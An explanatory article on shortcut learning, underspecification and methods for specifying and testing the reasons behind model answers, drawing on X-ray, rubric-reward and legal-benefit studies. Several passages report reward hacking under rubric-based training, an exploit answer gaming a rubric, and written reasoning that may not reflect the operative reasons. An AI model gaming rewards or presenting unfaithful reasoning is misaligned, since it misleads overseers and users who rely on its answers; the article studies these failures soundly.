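# Training AI models to be right for the right reasons: how to specify, train and check the reasons behind an answer

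## Why a correct answer does not show that the reasons were right

To train a machine-learning model, people supply example inputs with the correct answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The procedure sets no condition on how the model reaches an answer, so a model can be correct on nearly every test case while relying on something its users would reject as a reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also hold up on new data and agree with what experts know about the problem.

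A required reason is the basis the user demands for an answer, such as cloudy patches in the lungs for a diagnosis of pneumonia. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a required reason. The best-documented shortcuts are in medical imaging.

### The chest X-ray models

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays would still work at a hospital whose images were not used to train it. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained the network on pooled images from the first two. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above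 a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The network scored 0.931 on that test. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

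The team trained a second network solely to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. The heatmaps that highlighted the token came from this second network, not the pneumonia network. Even the second network didn't need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 patches in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The popular version of this story, which focuses on the token, is therefore a little misleading, since blacking out the token would have left the shortcut in place.

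The strongest evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the shortcut directly. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were split. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model looked at home and the worse it did elsewhere. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures carry wide margins of error.)

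Two years later, the COVID-19 pandemic produced a clearer case. Many published detectors had been trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections, however trivial, perfectly separated the positives from the negatives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and tested them on images from other hospitals. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, losing about half of its margin over chance. Models trained on a second dataset fell from 0.995 to 0.70, even though its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain, which should have made it safer.

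DeGrave and colleagues then took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped their small text markers, which show left and right. The model's output for the negative image rose from odds of about one in a million to roughly even odds of COVID-19. Its output for the positive image fell by less and stayed positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The style of a letter "L" is not evidence of infection, yet it changed the output more than almost anything else in the picture. The harm was probably small, since DeGrave thought that clinical use of these detectors was "rare or nonexistent", according to an account by his department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

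Not every chest X-ray model fails at a new hospital. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight models trained on Stanford data on 420 NIH images and found none significantly worse than radiologists, perhaps because public datasets had grown larger and cleaner. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that models trained on NIH data ranked patients almost as well at Stanford as at NIH, and better at two hospitals in Hanoi. But the cut-off scores for flagging a case did not carry over. At Stanford, one network caught 0.8% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), against 42.4% at NIH, even though it still ranked those cases well.

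Good results at a new hospital do not show that a model's reasons were right either, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that learned to detect the tube would score well on the archives of any hospital that uses this treatment, but it would miss untreated patients in the emergency room, who still need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize features such as a patient's sex at new hospitals, so even the 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts.

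### Why the labels cannot settle it

The problem does not depend on X-rays or on neural networks. A model with two numbers in it will do:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is the required reason (say, the amount of cloudiness in the lungs), x₂ is a shortcut (the style of the marker), and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. Suppose x₁, x₂ and the correct answer y are equal in every training example. Then f = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and any weights that add up to 1 give the correct answer on all of these examples.

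| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Both features present, as in training | Required reason only | Shortcut only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answers are 1, 1 and 0, and only the first row matches all three. If x₁ still determines the answer in a new case, any weights that add up to 1 give an error of w₂(x₂ − x₁), which is zero whenever the two features agree. They also agree in a test set from the same source as the training set, so the error there is zero for any w₂, and adding a million more examples from that source doesn't change this.

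The starting weights, which most people would pick at random, determine which row training ends at, and so determine the reasons behind the model's answers. Training minimizes a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the model's outputs and the labels into a single number. A common choice is the average of (y − f)². The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts at (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

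D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The example above is such a system, with one equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1, and two unknowns. They found the same problem in real data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of a mostly British population, each using different stand-ins for groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test data. On non-British data their accuracy varied far more, and it was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

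The pneumonia network had a worse problem. In the two-feature example, the shortcut predicts the answer as well as the required reason does, but no better. On the pooled X-rays, a network that looked only at the lungs would have scored lower than one that also used the hospital, because an image is an imperfect guide to pneumonia and the hospital added real information about who was likely to have it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification, and the remedies differ. If the shortcut and the required reason predict equally well, a model can be right for the right reasons without losing measured accuracy, but if the shortcut improves accuracy, developers have to accept a lower score on the familiar test or change the data.

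*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls both kinds of failure shortcut learning, in which a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A person would tell them apart by shape, but the network used position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. The person who set the task intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicates this.

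So that information has to enter the training some other way, such as through a regularization term, an extra quantity that the designer adds to the loss to penalize some solutions more than others. Adding λw₂² to the loss above, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, breaks the tie and leaves (1, 0) as the only minimum. The usual regularization term, λ(w₁² + w₂²), also breaks the tie, but it shrinks both weights alike, so the minimum is close to (0.5, 0.5). The first term works because the designer knew that x₂ was the shortcut and penalized its weight.

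### Operative reasons and stated reasons

We can tell what a model with two weights relies on by reading the weights, but we cannot do this for the pneumonia network, which has roughly seven million. People may be tempted to go by an explanation instead, so we need to distinguish the operative reason from the stated reason. The operative reason is whatever in the input or the model's computation actually produced the answer. The stated reason is what the model or an explanation tool gives as the basis for the answer.

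Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer who is convinced by tarot-style cards that a client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence and sees that it is sound. But the crime is so horrible that only the cards, and not the argument alone, could overcome the wish to see the client guilty. If asked in court, the lawyer would no doubt still give the argument as the reason. Lehrer thought the lawyer might nevertheless know the client is innocent, but Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the cards alone fixed the belief. Most accounts agree with Goldman at least that a belief is based on whatever causes it in the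 right way. For a model, the useful approach is likewise to look for what would change the answer if it were changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers.

Explanation tools can leave users in the same position as that court. A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the areas with most influence on the model's output. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether hospitals could use misplaced maps to detect wrong answers, using 303,768 decisions for each of two models. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and combined that measure with the model's confidence to detect errors. Adding the map measure never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and it made the detector worse for one model at the Hanoi hospitals. A map that looks medically sensible is weak evidence that the answer is correct, and even weaker evidence that the model's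 reason was right.

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning with an automatic answer check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is called outcome supervision because the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so the attempt is rewarded. But crossing out the shared digit in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. A reader could catch this mistake because the bad step appears in the written reasoning. However, the written reasoning might also show a flawless calculation that had no part in producing the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons match the reasons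 that actually produced the answer, and a correct answer is no evidence of it.

### What the reasons are needed for

A correct answer is enough if a hospital's patients, scanners and habits never change and people act on the model's outputs only as the test assumed. Under those conditions, a shortcut that passed the test would keep working. Similarly, DeGrave told the Allen School that a model is "not wrong per se" if it estimates from an X-ray that a patient is old and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. But a physician expects the X-ray to add evidence of disease to what is already in the patient's file. If the model's output actually reflects the patient's age, the physician will count age twice.

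Conditions do change, and using the model can change them. Ross and colleagues describe a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care first, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the records, because hospitals had given them better care. If doctors had used the model to decide who could wait, they would have taken away the care that had lowered the risk.

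Other users need the reasons so that they can contest a decision. If an agency refuses someone a benefit, they can appeal by showing that it misread a condition of the law, but only if those conditions produced the refusal. The experiment with a fictional welfare benefit, described under "Building test cases for each required reason", shows that high accuracy does not guarantee this. In science, the goal is often to find the reason. Geirhos and colleagues begin with Newton, whose one law covered the tides, the orbits of the planets and falling objects. A model that predicted the tides perfectly from a table of past tides could not have predicted orbits or falling objects.

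Researchers have three main ways of training for the reasons as well as the answer. Process supervision rewards or penalizes each step of the written reasoning. Explanation constraints use attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They add a regularization term that pushes the model's attributions towards the parts an expert has marked as relevant. Causal regularization adds a term that discourages reliance on features that do not cause the outcome the model predicts, often by comparing data from sources, such as different hospitals, where those features are related to the outcome in different ways.

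## Writing down the reasons a model must use

Someone has to write down a required reason before training or testing can use it. There are five common forms, and one medical question can illustrate them all. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much bicarbonate his blood lacks, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The recommended dose is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. A model could also have produced "150" by recalling a similar case.

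| Form | Specimen for the bicarbonate question | Who can write it | Main cost | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Full requirement = base deficit × weight × 0.3; give only part of it in the first four hours | Someone who knows the accepted procedure | Finding every condition and exception | Judgments that nobody can reduce to conditions |
| Mask | "65 kg" is relevant to the full requirement; "50-year-old" is not | Anyone who can recognize the relevant parts, or sometimes software | Marking examples one at a time | How the relevant parts combine |
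| Claim schema | Blanks for the full requirement, the share to give now, and the danger of giving it all | An expert, together with whoever builds the checker | A way to check each claim | Any reason that has no blank |
| Grading rubric | Points for the formula, for the smaller dose and for explaining the risk | Experts, or a language model that has an expert's answer | A rubric for each question and a judge for each answer | Faults that the writer did not foresee |
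| Causal graph or list of changes | Doubling the weight must double the full requirement; changing the patient's name must change nothing | Someone who knows how the quantities affect one another | Making realistic altered examples | Why the answer should depend on these things |

Rules are the most exact form. They suit fields that already use written conditions, such as welfare benefits (the next section uses a fictional benefit with six conditions). A claim schema works best where a program can check every claim, as it can for chess positions (see "Rewarding correct reasoning steps").

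A mask has the same shape as the input, with a 1 on every part that should not affect the answer and a 0 everywhere else. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) tested masks on images of 5 × 5 pixels in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels were all the same color and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colors. In the other class, neither was true. A mask can direct a model to the corners, but it can't specify that the model should check whether their colors match.

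A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses one to create training pairs for a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on just one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, because both are useless there. Nobody has to list the shortcuts the reward model should ignore, a list that could be endless. But the method depends on the language model's list of good attributes.

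### "Must rely on" and "must not rely on"

Adding a second shortcut, x₃, to the two-weight model from the previous section gives f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. If all three features agree in training, any weights that add up to 1 fit the labels. The prohibition w₂ = 0 ("must not rely on the marker") allows the weights (0, 0, 1), which rely entirely on the second shortcut. The requirement w₁ ≥ 0.5 ("must rely on the lungs") allows (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives the marker half the weight.

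A model can also satisfy a prohibition by ignoring nearly all of its input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, trained networks to detect skin cancer on photographs in which about half of the harmless spots had a colored patch beside them. When they applied Ross and colleagues' penalty, the network became insensitive to both the patches and the skin. Its lowest accuracy on any group of images rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, but its average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that a model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another.

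Even so, prohibitions are easier than requirements to turn into a training penalty. Ross's penalty acts on input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. A penalty could push these gradients up in relevant places or down in irrelevant ones. Ross chose the second option because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. In a clear-cut case, it should be small. For example, if both lungs are full of cloudy patches, the diagnosis should not change when one patch fades a little.

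Prohibiting every reason except the required one comes closer to making the model use it, since the model must still get the answers right and has nothing else to use. On the tiny images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 when Ross penalized it for using any pixel outside the corners. On real images, though, the permitted area can also contain shortcuts. For example, a mask that permits only the chest still lets the model use the chest tube.

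### One route or any valid route

Suppose a student has to prove that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. One proof shows that the sides are equal and one angle is right, and another uses the diagonals. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this problem to show a language model how to write rubrics, and they forbid criteria that apply to only one method. Their example rubric gives one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying enough properties to complete it, and three for connecting those properties to the conclusion. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal loses points, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

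A specification that requires one line of reasoning will reject other sound reasoning. The bicarbonate rubric risks this because one of its two most heavily weighted items requires the formula. A doctor who instead reasoned soundly from a small first dose and a repeat blood test would lose those points.

If a rubric accepts any valid method, the grader must judge unfamiliar arguments and will sometimes be wrong. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score solutions against their rubrics. Of the solutions that got full marks, 17.6% had reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The researchers add that a fixed scorer may also undervalue new but valid reasoning as the model in training improves, even when the rubric allows any valid method.

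Which error is worse depends on the use. In mathematics, any valid proof is acceptable. Requiring a single line of reasoning makes sense when people are entitled to a particular procedure, as when a statute lists the grounds for refusing a benefit or a hospital has adopted a clinical guideline.

### Causes and justifications

A cause of a decision is a factor that helped to produce it, while a justification is a factor that makes the decision right by the standards that apply. Suppose loan officers turned down applicants partly because of the ethnic makeup of their neighborhoods. An accurate causal graph of those decisions would include the neighborhood, and a model that learned to rely on the causes of past decisions would turn down the same people. Comparing branches of the bank, as causal regularization might, would not expose the problem if every branch had behaved the same way. The required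 reasons have to come from lending law and the bank's legitimate policy, and somebody with the authority to interpret them has to write them down. (In law, the people with that authority often disagree, as "Legal reasons behind a correctly predicted judgment" describes.)

Even when nobody has acted improperly, the causes of an outcome can differ from the facts that justify a decision about it. In the pneumonia records from the previous section, asthma led to better outcomes because patients with asthma received extra care, but it could never justify giving a patient less care. Cloudy patches in the lungs, on the other hand, are the right basis for diagnosing pneumonia even though they are an effect of it and not a cause.

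Calling an attribute "causal" can hide a judgment about what ought to count. Srivastava and colleagues treat factual accuracy as a causal attribute of a good answer and length as a spurious one. But if the people who compared the answers preferred longer ones for their length, length did cause their choices. The language model's list of causal attributes is a list of justifications, so someone should check whether each attribute ought to count.

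### How many annotations, and how good

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) gives a general definition that covers masks and many other specifications. Let g(h, x) be the explanation of model h on input x, such as its input gradients, and let C(x) be the set of explanations an expert would accept for x. The model satisfies the specification if g(h, x) is in C(x) for every x. For example, C(x) could contain every explanation in which feature 1 has a larger gradient than feature 2.

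Training needs fewer labeled examples under such a constraint because there are fewer models to choose between. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error that includes the error of the best allowed model plus a term that grows with the variety of allowed models. Tightening the constraint shrinks that term but can raise the best allowed model's error. If an expert marked the lungs as irrelevant by mistake, the constraint would exclude every good model, and adding masks with the same mistake would only enforce it more strictly.

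Ghitu and colleagues tested the number and quality of masks on images with an added corner patch whose shade revealed the label. They damaged the masks by enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly or putting them in the wrong place. Enlarging did the most harm, because an enlarged mask also covers features the model should use. Shrinking made little difference. As they removed masks, their best method kept its accuracy on the worst-performing group until none were left, while older methods quickly got worse. They conclude that annotators should prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

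I think the finding on quality is sounder than a precise claim about the number of masks could be. As Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, they also weakened the usual regularization term, which shrinks all weights alike. When they left that term at full strength, the number of masks hardly affected any method that used it. They suspect that this term produced much of the benefit that earlier papers had credited to the masks.

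The number of masks needed also depends on how training uses them. To switch a network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, Ross needed about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some masked examples, 50 were enough.

For rubrics, the expensive part is expert time. HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 grading criteria from clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a language model could write such rubrics instead. They trained the same small model on different sets of rubrics and scored its answers to 1,000 held-out conversations with the clinicians' criteria:

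| Source of the training rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 34.8% |
| Language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |

The gap between the top two rows is small, so an expert's good answer may be about as useful as an expert's rubric, and the answer may already exist. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Rubrics also take less computation than some alternatives. Mang and colleagues estimate that a rubric takes one call to a large model per problem, whereas having that model score every step of ten solutions would take about 200.

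### Rubrics as training signals

To train on a rubric, developers need to turn it into one number. Gunjal and colleagues use

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if a judge (usually a language model) finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. They set the weight at 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are errors to avoid. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. Now consider an answer that recommends 150 mEq and warns that giving the full amount at once is dangerous, but includes no calculation. It meets one essential item, one important item and the pitfall item, and earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. That is almost half the reward without the formula. Nor does any item ask why the dose should be 150 mEq and not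 300.

Rubrics can still improve reasoning considerably. Mang and colleagues trained one small model on rubric scores and another on final answers alone, then gave each 1,024 attempts at every problem from a 2024 mathematics contest. The answer-trained model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution on 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the rubric-trained model. Across their tests, unexplained jumps to the correct result fell from 175 to 50, although harmless slips rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions grew longer. The same large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics and judged the reasoning. A check against human graders found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but Mang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), likewise concludes that rubrics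 add value even where answers can be checked automatically.

The most worrying result comes from medicine. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubrics with a reliable judge. Three leading language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they graded without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and far less concise. This also casts some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' scores for medical conversations, which also came from rubrics.

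Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded things that an answer should contain, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Unlike masks, which are mostly prohibitions, rubrics are mostly requirements, and a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is only correlational. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, so adding pitfalls may not solve the problem. They think a language model writes poor pitfalls because it can't easily predict how another model will fail.

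The wording of each criterion also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that all three stronger judges refused. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. Writers can reduce this error by putting one condition in each criterion. Missing requirements are harder to fix. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes rubrics from language models that left out essential criteria or specified them incompletely, so poor answers could earn full reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) says a model can also raise its score by displaying effort, such as by rechecking its work, without improving the answer.

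### When nobody knows the right reason

A user who doesn't know the right reason can still set conditions on it. The reason may have to take a certain form (a short formula, or a citation for every claim), be easy to check, or agree with known facts. For instance, a new theory of gravity has to predict the orbits astronomers already observe. Several reasons may meet all the conditions, as both rules do for the tiny colored images.

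Ross finds candidate reasons by training a model, masking the features with the largest input gradients, training another model that has to avoid them, and repeating until accuracy drops sharply. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons, which only requires recognizing a good reason on sight. On the tiny images, the first two models used the two rules and the third did no better than chance. On handwritten digits with gray patches that revealed the label, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean digits. The method fails if the first model uses every feature, because the next mask then covers everything.

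A specification has to allow for questions that the evidence cannot definitely answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked language models to write rubrics for such questions. One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based on documents that gave no such figure and reported no trials on preventing infection. One model's rubric gave full credit on prevention for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

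Such answers beat or matched the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates are rough. On a harder set of 45 questions, one rubric writer's rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% when only the model setup that checked for unsupported claims was changed.

Qin and colleagues also wrote a certificate for each question, listing the statements an honest answer must, may and must not make. Rubrics that followed the certificates failed on none of the 45 harder questions, though this is partly because the same certificates defined failure. Certificates also need to be written carefully, since an early one, for a question about vitamin D and mortality, prohibited an unsupported "yes" but allowed an equally unsupported "no".

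## Building test cases for each required reason

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a required reason is to give it a dedicated test set of cases in which that reason alone decides the answer. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, built an early one for a fictional welfare benefit. Because he had made up the benefit, he knew exactly what the right reasons were and could compare a network's reasons with them, which he could not have done in an area of law that nobody fully understood.

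### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in the hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
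6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Twelve facts about a claimant determine whether the claimant meets these conditions, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three small neural networks on 2,400 claims, half of them eligible. He designed each ineligible claim to fail one particular condition, with equal numbers for each of the six, and filled in the other facts at random. A random claimant usually fails several conditions, so the ineligible claims failed 4.1 of the six on average. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeats the experiment with modern software and calls this type A data.

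Bench-Capon's networks decided 98.75% to 99.25% of new type A claims correctly. He then varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. The output should have jumped from 0 (refuse) to 1 (pay) at 60 for women and 65 for men. In two of the networks it stayed close to 1 at every age, so they would have paid a pensioner's benefit to children. The third network did respond to age, but it put the gap between men's and women's qualifying ages at 15 years instead of five, and it was the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. All three ignored the distance condition.

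Steging and colleagues turned these checks into two test sets of 40,000 claims each. One varied only age and gender, and the other varied only distance and the type of patient. Their type A networks scored about 99% on ordinary claims, but only 50% to 53% on the age-and-gender set and 50% on the patient-and-distance set. Approving every claim would have scored 42.5% and 50% on those two sets, so the networks had learned very little about either condition.

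### Why four conditions were enough

Bench-Capon explained the high accuracy by counting. Suppose a network knows only conditions 2 to 5. Of the 1,200 ineligible claims, it correctly refuses the 800 designed to fail one of those four. The other 400 were designed to fail on age or distance, but their remaining facts are random. If each has an even chance of passing any one of the four known conditions, the number that pass all four is

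400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25

The network wrongly approves those 25 claims and gets everything else right, so its accuracy is 98.95%. Steging and colleagues' random claimants were even less likely to pass, since only about 19% had enough contributions and 30% had low enough capital. With their data, ignoring both conditions would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

Bench-Capon therefore made a second kind of data, now called type B, in which every ineligible claim fails exactly one condition. A network that ignores a condition misclassifies every claim that fails only that condition. The table gives Steging and colleagues' results, averaged over 50 runs. Ranges show the variation across networks of three sizes.

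| Training data | Ordinary claims (type A) | Single-failure claims (type B) | Age and gender | Patient and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 98.9–99.0% | 71.0–72.6% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 2,400 type B | 94.0–96.1% | 86.3–90.5% | 83.8–86.4% | 74.6–85.8% |
| 50,000 type A | 99.8% | 81.0–83.5% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 50,000 type B | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 96.7–98.5% | 95.7–97.2% |

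Switching from type A to type B claims, while keeping the number of claims the same, helped more than using twenty times as many type A claims. But at 2,400 claims, type B training lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by three to five points. A developer choosing between those networks by accuracy on ordinary claims would therefore have picked the ones with worse reasons.

A high score on single-failure claims can still hide a large error. Bench-Capon's retrained networks scored about 98% on them, but their output switched at age 45 for women and 50 for men, instead of 60 and 65. Claims that fail on age made up one-twelfth of the test, and the 15-year error affects only the oldest quarter of them, so it lowers the score by about two points. Steging and colleagues' networks switched at the correct ages after training on 50,000 type B claims.

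The networks could learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, networks of the same kind scored at least 97.7% on both dedicated sets, even with type A training. The earlier networks had lacked enough training cases in which age or distance determined the outcome.

It is unclear whether real records look more like type A or type B. Bench-Capon thought that people mostly claim benefits they have some chance of getting, so real refusals would tend to result from failing one or two conditions, as in type B. But he warned that this assumes claimants understand the rules. Steging and colleagues consider type A more realistic because its designer controls less of it. A developer who doesn't know the rules can't tell which type of data they have.

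An attribution tool would not have replaced the dedicated sets. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by the same team, applied SHAP, a widely used attribution tool. SHAP revealed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 type A claims, because distance scored no higher than the irrelevant facts. But it gave distance and patient type high scores for the network trained on 50,000, which got only 64% of the patient-and-distance set right. That network used the right facts but combined them wrongly, which a list of important facts can't show.

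### A real law

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on part of Dutch tort law, which sets five conditions for when someone must pay for damage they caused. One is that the act can be imputed to the person, meaning that it was their fault or that law or common opinion holds them answerable for its cause. Ten yes-or-no facts settle all five conditions, so only 1,024 cases are possible. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered nearly all the possibilities, were almost perfect. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of them, still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test.

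The dedicated set for imputability has 128 cases, and in 16 of them the act can't be imputed to the person. The networks trained on 500 cases scored 91% to 94% on this set, but a network that ignored imputability would score 87.5%. On the 16 cases, where the output should have been 0, the largest network's average output was 0.875.

Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the network was wrong in 87.5% of those cases. That doesn't fit its accuracy of 91.45% on the whole set, which means it made only about 11 errors in total, or at most 68% of the 16 cases. By either figure, the network mostly ignored imputability.

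Here too, the small number of relevant cases explains the failure. Of the 1,024 possible cases, 912 create no duty to pay, and only 16 of those fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 no-duty cases would contain about four of them. A model that ignored imputability would lose less than one point on the ordinary test.

### The procedure

Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers test each component of a program separately. With the retraining step that they added later, it works as follows:

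1. Check accuracy on ordinary cases. There is little point in studying the reasons of a model that can't do the task.
2. Build a dedicated test set for each required reason. Satisfy every other condition and vary the facts behind this one across their full range. Work out what a model that ignored the reason would score, because that is the baseline.
3. Read the failures as well as the score. Plotting the output against age showed Bench-Capon that his networks switched 15 years early.
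4. Change the training data so that more cases turn on the neglected reason alone.
5. Retest on fresh cases, including the ordinary test and the dedicated sets for the other reasons.

*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, by the same team, tried this on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had reduced the article to five issues that depend on 32 yes-or-no factors, and the team generated artificial cases from that model. (For real court judgments, see "Legal reasons behind a correctly predicted judgment".) On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.5 on the ordinary test but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complex issues. Retraining on cases that failed only one issue raised those scores to 98.3 and 99.1 and slightly raised the ordinary score. Retraining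 helped most when there was little training data. It still improved the ordinary score when the team corrupted the data, as long as they reversed fewer than about 30% of the factors.

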